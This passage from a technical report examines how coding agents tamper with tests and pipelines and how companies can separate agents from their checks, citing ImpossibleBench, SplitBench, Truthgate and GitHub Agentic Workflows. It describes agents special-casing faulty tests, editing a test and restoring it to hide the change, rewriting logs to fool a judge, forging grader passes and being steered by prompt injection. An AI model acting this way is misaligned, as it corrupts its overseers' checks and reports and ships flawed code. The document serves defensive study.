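Agents probably tamper less in ordinary work than in benchmarks. Every task in ImpossibleBench is impossible to pass honestly, and its main setup made agents keep trying. An agent at a company can usually leave a test failing and explain why in the pull request, and GPT-5 rarely cheated when it had a similar option. A company's reviewers can also see a deleted test in the diff, while most benchmarks have no reviewer.

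Commercial products also come with instructions and safeguards that research tests often leave out. OpenAI reran its cybersecurity evaluation with the instructions and software of its Codex product. In preliminary results, the models' tendency to break into other systems could fall to less than 1% of its former level. The experiment measured break-ins, not test tampering, so it is better evidence that such safeguards can reduce misbehavior than of any particular rate of tampering.

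Other differences make company pipelines more exposed. The benchmarks gave agents a few test files to edit, while a company's repository may also hold the thresholds, scan settings and workflow files. Companies also have tests that are wrong because the software's purpose has changed since they were written. When the Qwen Team built training tasks from real pull requests, it found some whose tests checked something unrelated to the description, and others whose tests required a spelling mistake in the output. These mismatches arose partly because the task descriptions left out what the original developers knew, and an agent given a two-line request by a colleague lacks much the same context.

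Letting agents retry slightly increases the risk of cheating. Across the models in ImpossibleBench, allowing several submissions raised the average cheating rate on contradictory SWE-bench tasks from 33% to 38%, and honest passes on the ordinary tasks from 80% to 83%. Most coding agents run the tests and retry until the tests pass.

Volume matters as well, because a small rate applied to many changes still gives a steady supply of bad ones. Suppose a company's agents make 2,000 changes a month, and 2% of them meet a test that no correct code can pass. If the agents tamper or overfit in half of those cases, and in 0.5% of the rest, the expected number of compromised changes is:

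2,000 × (0.02 × 0.5 + 0.98 × 0.005) ≈ 20 + 10 = 30

All of these inputs are invented, though the 50% is close to the rate for the stronger models in ImpossibleBench. In this example, the few broken tests cause two-thirds of the bad changes. Halving the number of broken tests would prevent about ten bad changes a month without changing the agents. If reviewers examined half of all changes and caught every problem in them, 15 of the original 30 bad changes would still go through.

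No public study appears to have measured how often agents tamper with tests in ordinary software work. Zhong and colleagues cite a developer who complained that an AI assistant "just casually deleted my test file", but one complaint can't establish how common this is. Ghaleb counted how often agents changed pipeline files, but not how many of those changes weakened a check.

The Qwen Team has records of more than 125,000 real work sessions between a coding assistant and senior engineers at its company. An AI model sorted the engineers' objections by cause, attributing 57% to errors in carrying out the task and 21% to misunderstandings of it. Neither category shows whether the assistant altered a test, and engineers can object only to tampering they notice.

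A company could estimate how often its own agents tamper with tests by sampling merged changes in which an agent edited a test, a threshold or a workflow file, and asking someone who knows the code whether the task required the edit. Overfitting would take more work to find, since someone would have to write new tests for code that already passes the old ones.

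## Keeping the agent apart from its checks, and what that costs

Accountants use separation of duties so that the clerk who enters an invoice cannot also approve its payment. This guards against mistakes as well as theft because a second person has to look. In a delivery pipeline, it means that whoever writes a change should not control the rule used to check it, the machine that runs the check, or the identity that approves it. A coding agent breaks this principle if it can edit the workflow file, leave files on the machine that tests its work, or use an account that counts as a reviewer.

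### Who may edit, run and approve each part

The table applies the principle to the online shop's repository. In this invented example, the shop has six developers, two of whom look after the pipeline, and a coding agent that opens pull requests from its own account.

| Part | Who may edit it | Who or what may run it | Who approves an edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | The agent and all developers | A job without secrets | A developer who did not ask for the change, if it alters an old test |
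| Workflow files | The two pipeline developers | GitHub, when a pull request or merge arrives | The other pipeline developer |
| Agent instruction files | All developers | The reviewing agent, using the main branch's copy | A second developer |
| Release job | The two pipeline developers, in a separate repository | GitHub, after a merge to the main branch and a developer's approval | The other pipeline developer |
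| Deployment identity | A cloud administrator | The release job only | A second administrator |

The agent must be able to edit tests because the fix to the price rounding changes one. The shop therefore runs both the main branch's tests and the pull request's tests on the new code. If an old test fails, or the pull request deletes one, the pipeline sends the change to a developer, who decides whether the test or the code was wrong.

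The agent may not edit workflow files. If a new feature needs an extra tool on the runner, the agent asks for it in an issue and a pipeline developer makes the edit. A GitHub project can use a file called CODEOWNERS to name the people who must review changes to particular files. The shop has to protect that file too, or the agent could propose removing the reviewers' names. The ordinary trigger uses the pull request's own version of the workflow file, so review at merge comes too late to protect the test run. The test job therefore holds no secrets.

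The cloud provider stores the rule that controls what can use the deployment identity, so nobody can change it through a pull request. Only the release job on the main branch can use the identity, and the identity cannot create keys or alter its own permissions.

The shop must also guard against forged results, like those in the wfx-loot campaign. GitLab warns in *Merge request approval policies* that these policies do not check whether scan results are authentic. A rule that requires a clean scan is therefore only as reliable as the job that writes the scan report. If the agent can edit that job, it can satisfy the rule without a scan.

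This arrangement needs enough people to review changes. The shop has only two pipeline developers, so urgent repairs wait when one is on holiday. A project with a single maintainer can protect its files from the agent, but nobody else can review the maintainer's edits.

### How GitHub Agentic Workflows separates proposing from writing

GitHub Agentic Workflows applies a similar separation to agents that run as steps in the pipeline. A project's owner describes the agent's task in ordinary language, with settings at the top, and GitHub's software turns this into a workflow file. In GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026), the company explains why an ordinary job is unsuitable. All its parts share one "trust domain", so an agent could read credentials meant for another step. GitHub's *Security Architecture* describes a run in separate jobs:

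1. The agent job has read-only permissions. The agent works in a container behind a firewall that allows only listed sites, and a separate container holds the key to the AI model and forwards the agent's requests.
2. When the agent wants to post a comment or open a pull request, it records a request in a file, because it has no permission to do either.
3. After the agent stops, a detection job gives the requests and any proposed code to a second AI agent, which looks for leaked secrets, malicious code and policy violations. This job cannot write to the repository either, and returns only a pass or a fail.
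4. If the result is a pass, another job with narrow write permissions checks the requests against the owner's limits, removes unsafe content and carries them out.

A stranger might use a bug report to get the shop's agent to try to leak its token and open fifty pull requests. The token would have read-only access, the firewall would block connections to unlisted sites, and the write job would by default accept only one pull request per run.

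The design also addresses the flaw that Wang and colleagues found in Google's example workflow, where a stranger's text could lead the model to name an unrelated issue. In GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026), the write job takes the issue number from the event that started the run. The agent can choose a different issue only if the owner has explicitly allowed it.

GitHub's *Safe Outputs (Pull Requests)* lists files that the write job won't change by default, including everything in the folder that holds workflow files, the CODEOWNERS file, agents' instruction files, and package manifests. An owner can lift the restriction, or have the job open an issue so that a person can apply or reject the change.

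Ordinary test files are not on the list. An agent can therefore weaken a test and change the code it covers in the same pull request, and by default only a reviewer can stop it. Owners can limit an agent to named files, but an agent that fixes bugs usually needs to edit tests. Pull requests created this way also don't start the project's other workflows unless the owner configures a way to trigger them, so the reviewer may see no test results.

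Some optional settings give the agent part of the approver's role. According to GitHub's *Safe Outputs*, an owner can let an agent's request approve a workflow run that is waiting for a maintainer. An experimental option merges pull requests after configured checks pass, but not into the default branch. Owners can also give a workflow direct write permissions or add custom jobs, which GitHub describes as separate trust boundaries.

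The detection job uses the same AI engine as the main agent by default, according to GitHub's *Threat Detection*, so text that misleads one may mislead the other. Owners can choose a different engine, add conventional scanners or switch detection off. If detection fails for any reason, such as a network fault, no writes go ahead. This is the right default for security, but a false alarm or a timeout on a large change can discard the agent's work.

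GitHub's specification lists a "residual risk" for each threat. For prompt injection, the risk is that an agent may produce "legitimate-seeming but contextually inappropriate content within configured limits". A subtly flawed code change fits that description. The design can stop an agent from merging the change directly, but somebody still has to recognise the flaw.

### Separating the grader from the code it grades

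Tests have to run the code they check, and that code can interfere with them. Blocking the agent's access to the test files is not enough if the code it wrote can tamper with the test software while both run on the same machine.

*Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem in benchmarks for coding agents. Its system, SplitBench, uses three separate environments. The agent writes its solution in the first. SplitBench then stops the agent, copies the changed files to a fresh second environment and runs the code there. The expected answers stay in the third, with a trusted program called the Oracle, which compares them with the results and assigns the score.

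In one task, the agent must extend a small programming language so that it can select every second letter of a word. The second environment receives the input "abcdef" and returns whatever the agent's code produces. Only the Oracle has the expected answer, "ace". A message that all the tests passed has no effect, because the Oracle checks only the returned values.

The researchers used AI agents to convert two existing benchmarks, and succeeded with 180 of 202 tasks at a median cost of about $10 each. SplitBench and the original graders agreed in 98.7% of 1,374 comparisons on the same solutions. In 12 of the 18 disagreements, the agent had changed the tests to suit its own code or added tests that didn't compile. The original grader used the agent's versions of the tests, while SplitBench used the benchmark's own tests.

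The conversion process included 429 attacks on the grading. The original graders accepted 230 of them (54%) and SplitBench accepted none. The researchers admitted a converted task only after it had rejected the attacks on it, so the zero is less impressive than it looks. The 54% is more informative because it shows how easily a program can fool a grader that runs beside it.

A separate trial gave a better test of SplitBench. The researchers told Claude Opus 5.5 to get a passing score without solving the task. In the harder version, the model could read all the grading code but not the expected answers. It completed 168 attempts, and SplitBench rejected 126 (75%). The other 42 passed for these reasons:

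| Why the attempt passed | Attempts |
|---|---|
| The benchmark's own tests were too weak | 33 |
| The model used answers that were already public | 5 |
| The code returned the right values without the required implementation | 3 |
| The converted task contained a mistake | 1 |
| SplitBench itself had a flaw | 0 |

One task required the number of tokens in a collection of text, but its test checked only that the right number appeared somewhere in a file. The model submitted a file containing every number below ten million. It exploited weak tests in 34 of the trial's 180 tasks. Separating the grader from the model prevents forged passes but doesn't fix weak tests. The researchers told the model not to try to escape its container, so the trial did not measure that risk.

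A company would find SplitBench harder to use than a benchmark's operators do, because a company's tests usually sit in the repository and its developers need to read them. Benchmarks have fixed answers that nobody needs to show the agent. SplitBench also cannot yet grade a running service or a speed target, which both matter for software like the shop's. The researchers left much of the benchmarks' regression testing, which checks that old features still work, in its original form. In 87 of the converted tasks, SplitBench accepts the test software's own report for those tests, and the agent's code could forge that report.

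The shop can still apply the principle to its most important calculations. It could keep a few hundred orders and their correct totals outside the repository, run the new code on those orders in a job without secrets, and compare the totals in a second job that never executes the agent's code. If the agent had hard-coded the price of one product, its code would then fail the comparison.

### A record the agent cannot edit

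A reviewer who suspects cheating needs to know what the agent did, but the usual session log sits on the machine where the agent works. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) tested a system that keeps the record elsewhere. The agent works in a sealed container, and a program outside it signs an entry for every tool the agent uses. When the agent finishes, the system copies the agent's files and runs hidden tests on the copy.

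Ghosh gave three Claude models the short programming problems from ImpossibleBench, where any pass is a cheat. Claude Sonnet 5.5 cheated on 39 of 180 tasks (21.7%), Opus 5.5 on 5 of 180 (2.8%) and Haiku 5.5 on 2 of 120 (1.7%). The models always did it by writing a special case for the faulty test. Ghosh then added one sentence to Sonnet's instructions and repeated 60 of the tasks:

| What the added sentence told the model | Tasks on which it cheated |
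|---|---|
| Nothing added | 22 of 60 |
| An AI reviewer will read the full transcript | 8 of 60 |
| A person will review the work | 6 of 60 |
| The session is recorded | 6 of 60 |
| Do not write special cases for tests | 1 of 60 |

Honest passes on the ordinary versions of the tasks stayed at 28 or 29 out of 30 in every condition. A plain rule worked better than any warning about being watched, so fear of detection may not explain the effect. In another trial, Ghosh offered Sonnet a second command line and falsely told it that nobody recorded or reviewed what happened there. Sonnet cheated on 4 of 60 tasks and never used the second command line to write the cheat.

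These sentences take almost no effort to add, and the shop should use them. But they may help less in a large repository, because strict wording had only a small effect on ImpossibleBench's bigger tasks. Ghosh tested the sentences on one model and on single-function problems. An instruction also offers little protection against an agent that an attacker is steering.

Ghosh also compared ways of detecting the 55 cheats from the first set of trials. An AI judge caught all of them, whether it read the full record or only the agent's final report. Fixed rules applied to the record caught 27. The final reports were enough for the judge because the models admitted every special case when asked to describe their work. When nobody asked, Sonnet and Opus mentioned none of their 52. A company could ask its agents to list any special cases in each pull request, as long as it treats the answer as a lead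 to check rather than as proof.

In a few cases, the protected record showed actions that the final files did not. In three sessions, Sonnet changed a faulty test so that it would pass, ran the tests and then restored the original, so a reviewer reading the diff would have seen no edit to the test. In a scripted demonstration, an agent rewrote its session log to hide two actions. This fooled a judge that read the log, but the signed record still contained both actions. Sonnet had the same opportunity in 40 trials and never altered its log.

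Ghosh concludes that a judge should read the record, not be replaced by it. The judge in these trials was Sonnet 5.5, so its perfect score may be partly due to judging its own family of models. AI judges missed far more of the cheating on ImpossibleBench's bigger tasks.

### Human approval as the last gate

Weak tests and believable but flawed changes both reach the person who approves the merge. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens to that person when agents write most of the code. It follows 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026 and covers 196,212 pull requests. In June 2025 the company's technology chief set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

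The company roughly reached the goal in the tenth month, by which time AI had written about 90% of the pull requests. The new pull requests were larger, and each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests as before. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. A larger share of the remaining human reviews were approvals without a comment.

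Developers did not revert a larger share of changes, and the rate of fixes after a merge did not rise either. This is good evidence that the extra code did not cause a wave of obvious failures, but weak evidence about security.

Developers revert a change when they notice it has broken something, but a security flaw usually leaves the program working. Cline's vulnerable issue-sorting workflow ran for seven weeks, and Aqua Security's dangerous trigger was in place for about four months before the first Trivy breach. Both worked as intended until someone exploited or reported them.

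Security flaws are also too rare to change the overall revert rate much. Suppose a company reverts 200 of every 10,000 changes for ordinary faults and 5 for security flaws, for a revert rate of 2.05%. If the number of security flaws triples and the company finds and reverts every one, the rate rises only to 2.15%. A difference that small would be hard to detect in a real study.

Output had nearly doubled only by the study's final month, so flaws in the newest changes had little time to surface. The share of changes that were reverted stayed constant, so each developer's work now leads to about twice as many reverted changes.

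Public projects show a similar strain. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, analysed leading open-source AI projects. People reviewed AI-written pull requests less often than other pull requests, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. By June 2026, reviewers wrote 36% as many comments per thousand lines of code as in early 2024. Some of that fall may be harmless, for instance if automated reviewers now raise the minor points first.

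Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). The figure shows that people are still involved in most changes, but not whether anyone reviewed the code. A developer who tells an agent to try again has steered the change, perhaps without reading the result. Bodkin and colleagues quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam as saying, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore."

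Companies can use their reviewers better by deciding which changes most need human review. If a company's agents make 2,000 changes a month and each review takes 15 minutes, reviewing everything takes 500 hours, or about three people working full time. In Ghaleb's sample, about 7% of agents' pull requests changed pipeline files. At that rate, the company would have 140 such changes a month and could spend half an hour on each, or 70 hours in total.

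The company would save this time by relying on tests and automated review for the other 1,860 changes, but ordinary application code can do serious damage too. It would do better to also have a person review every change to code that handles payments, logins or customer data, even though this would take more hours.

### Delays, refusals and pressure to relax the rules

Each of these protections slows something down. In Soualhi and Suleiman's main sample, changes that included deployment files already took much longer to merge, and requiring a second reviewer can only add to the wait. The extra machine time matters less, since GitHub says its separated writes require one additional job.

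Outside contributors face a different drawback. GitHub's *Security Best Practices* explains that workflows started by a pull request ignore outsiders' forks by default, so a newcomer's contribution gets no agent review unless the owner changes the setting. Isbarov and colleagues' defence tests showed the same trade-off. An open-source project may lose volunteers if their work waits for a busy maintainer.

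Reviewers can also start giving required approvals out of habit. A reviewer who has approved the agent's last hundred changes without finding a problem has little reason to expect one in the next, and the pipeline records the same approval whether or not anyone read the code. Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits, in which independent auditors choose a piece of work and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. If they can't, work on it stops until they can. The proposal is meant for companies that develop advanced AI, where nobody has yet shown that it works. A smaller firm could try a modest version by asking the approvers of a few merged changes each month what the code does.

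Delays and refusals create pressure to give the agent more access. In *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment*, Jaloza (2026) describes a dilemma Microsoft faced with its Azure SRE Agent, which helps run cloud services. Human review made the agent safer but less independent, while permanent credentials made it more independent but less safe. Microsoft responded by putting the controls in the software around the model. GitHub similarly argues in its specification that manual approval creates bottlenecks and defeats the purpose of automation. But software controls also obstruct work, and someone has the authority to loosen them.

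At the online shop, the agent that resizes product photos needs an image library. To add it, the agent has to edit the package list, which GitHub Agentic Workflows protects by default, so the write job rejects the whole pull request. After the third rejection, a developer may be tempted to lift the protection from every protected file. The agent could then rewrite its own instructions or the CODEOWNERS file, although it would still need a separate permission to edit workflow files.

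GitHub offers two narrower choices. The shop can exempt only the package list, or have the job turn each refused change into an issue for a person to handle. The second is safer because a new package may run its own code on the build machine as soon as the pipeline installs it.
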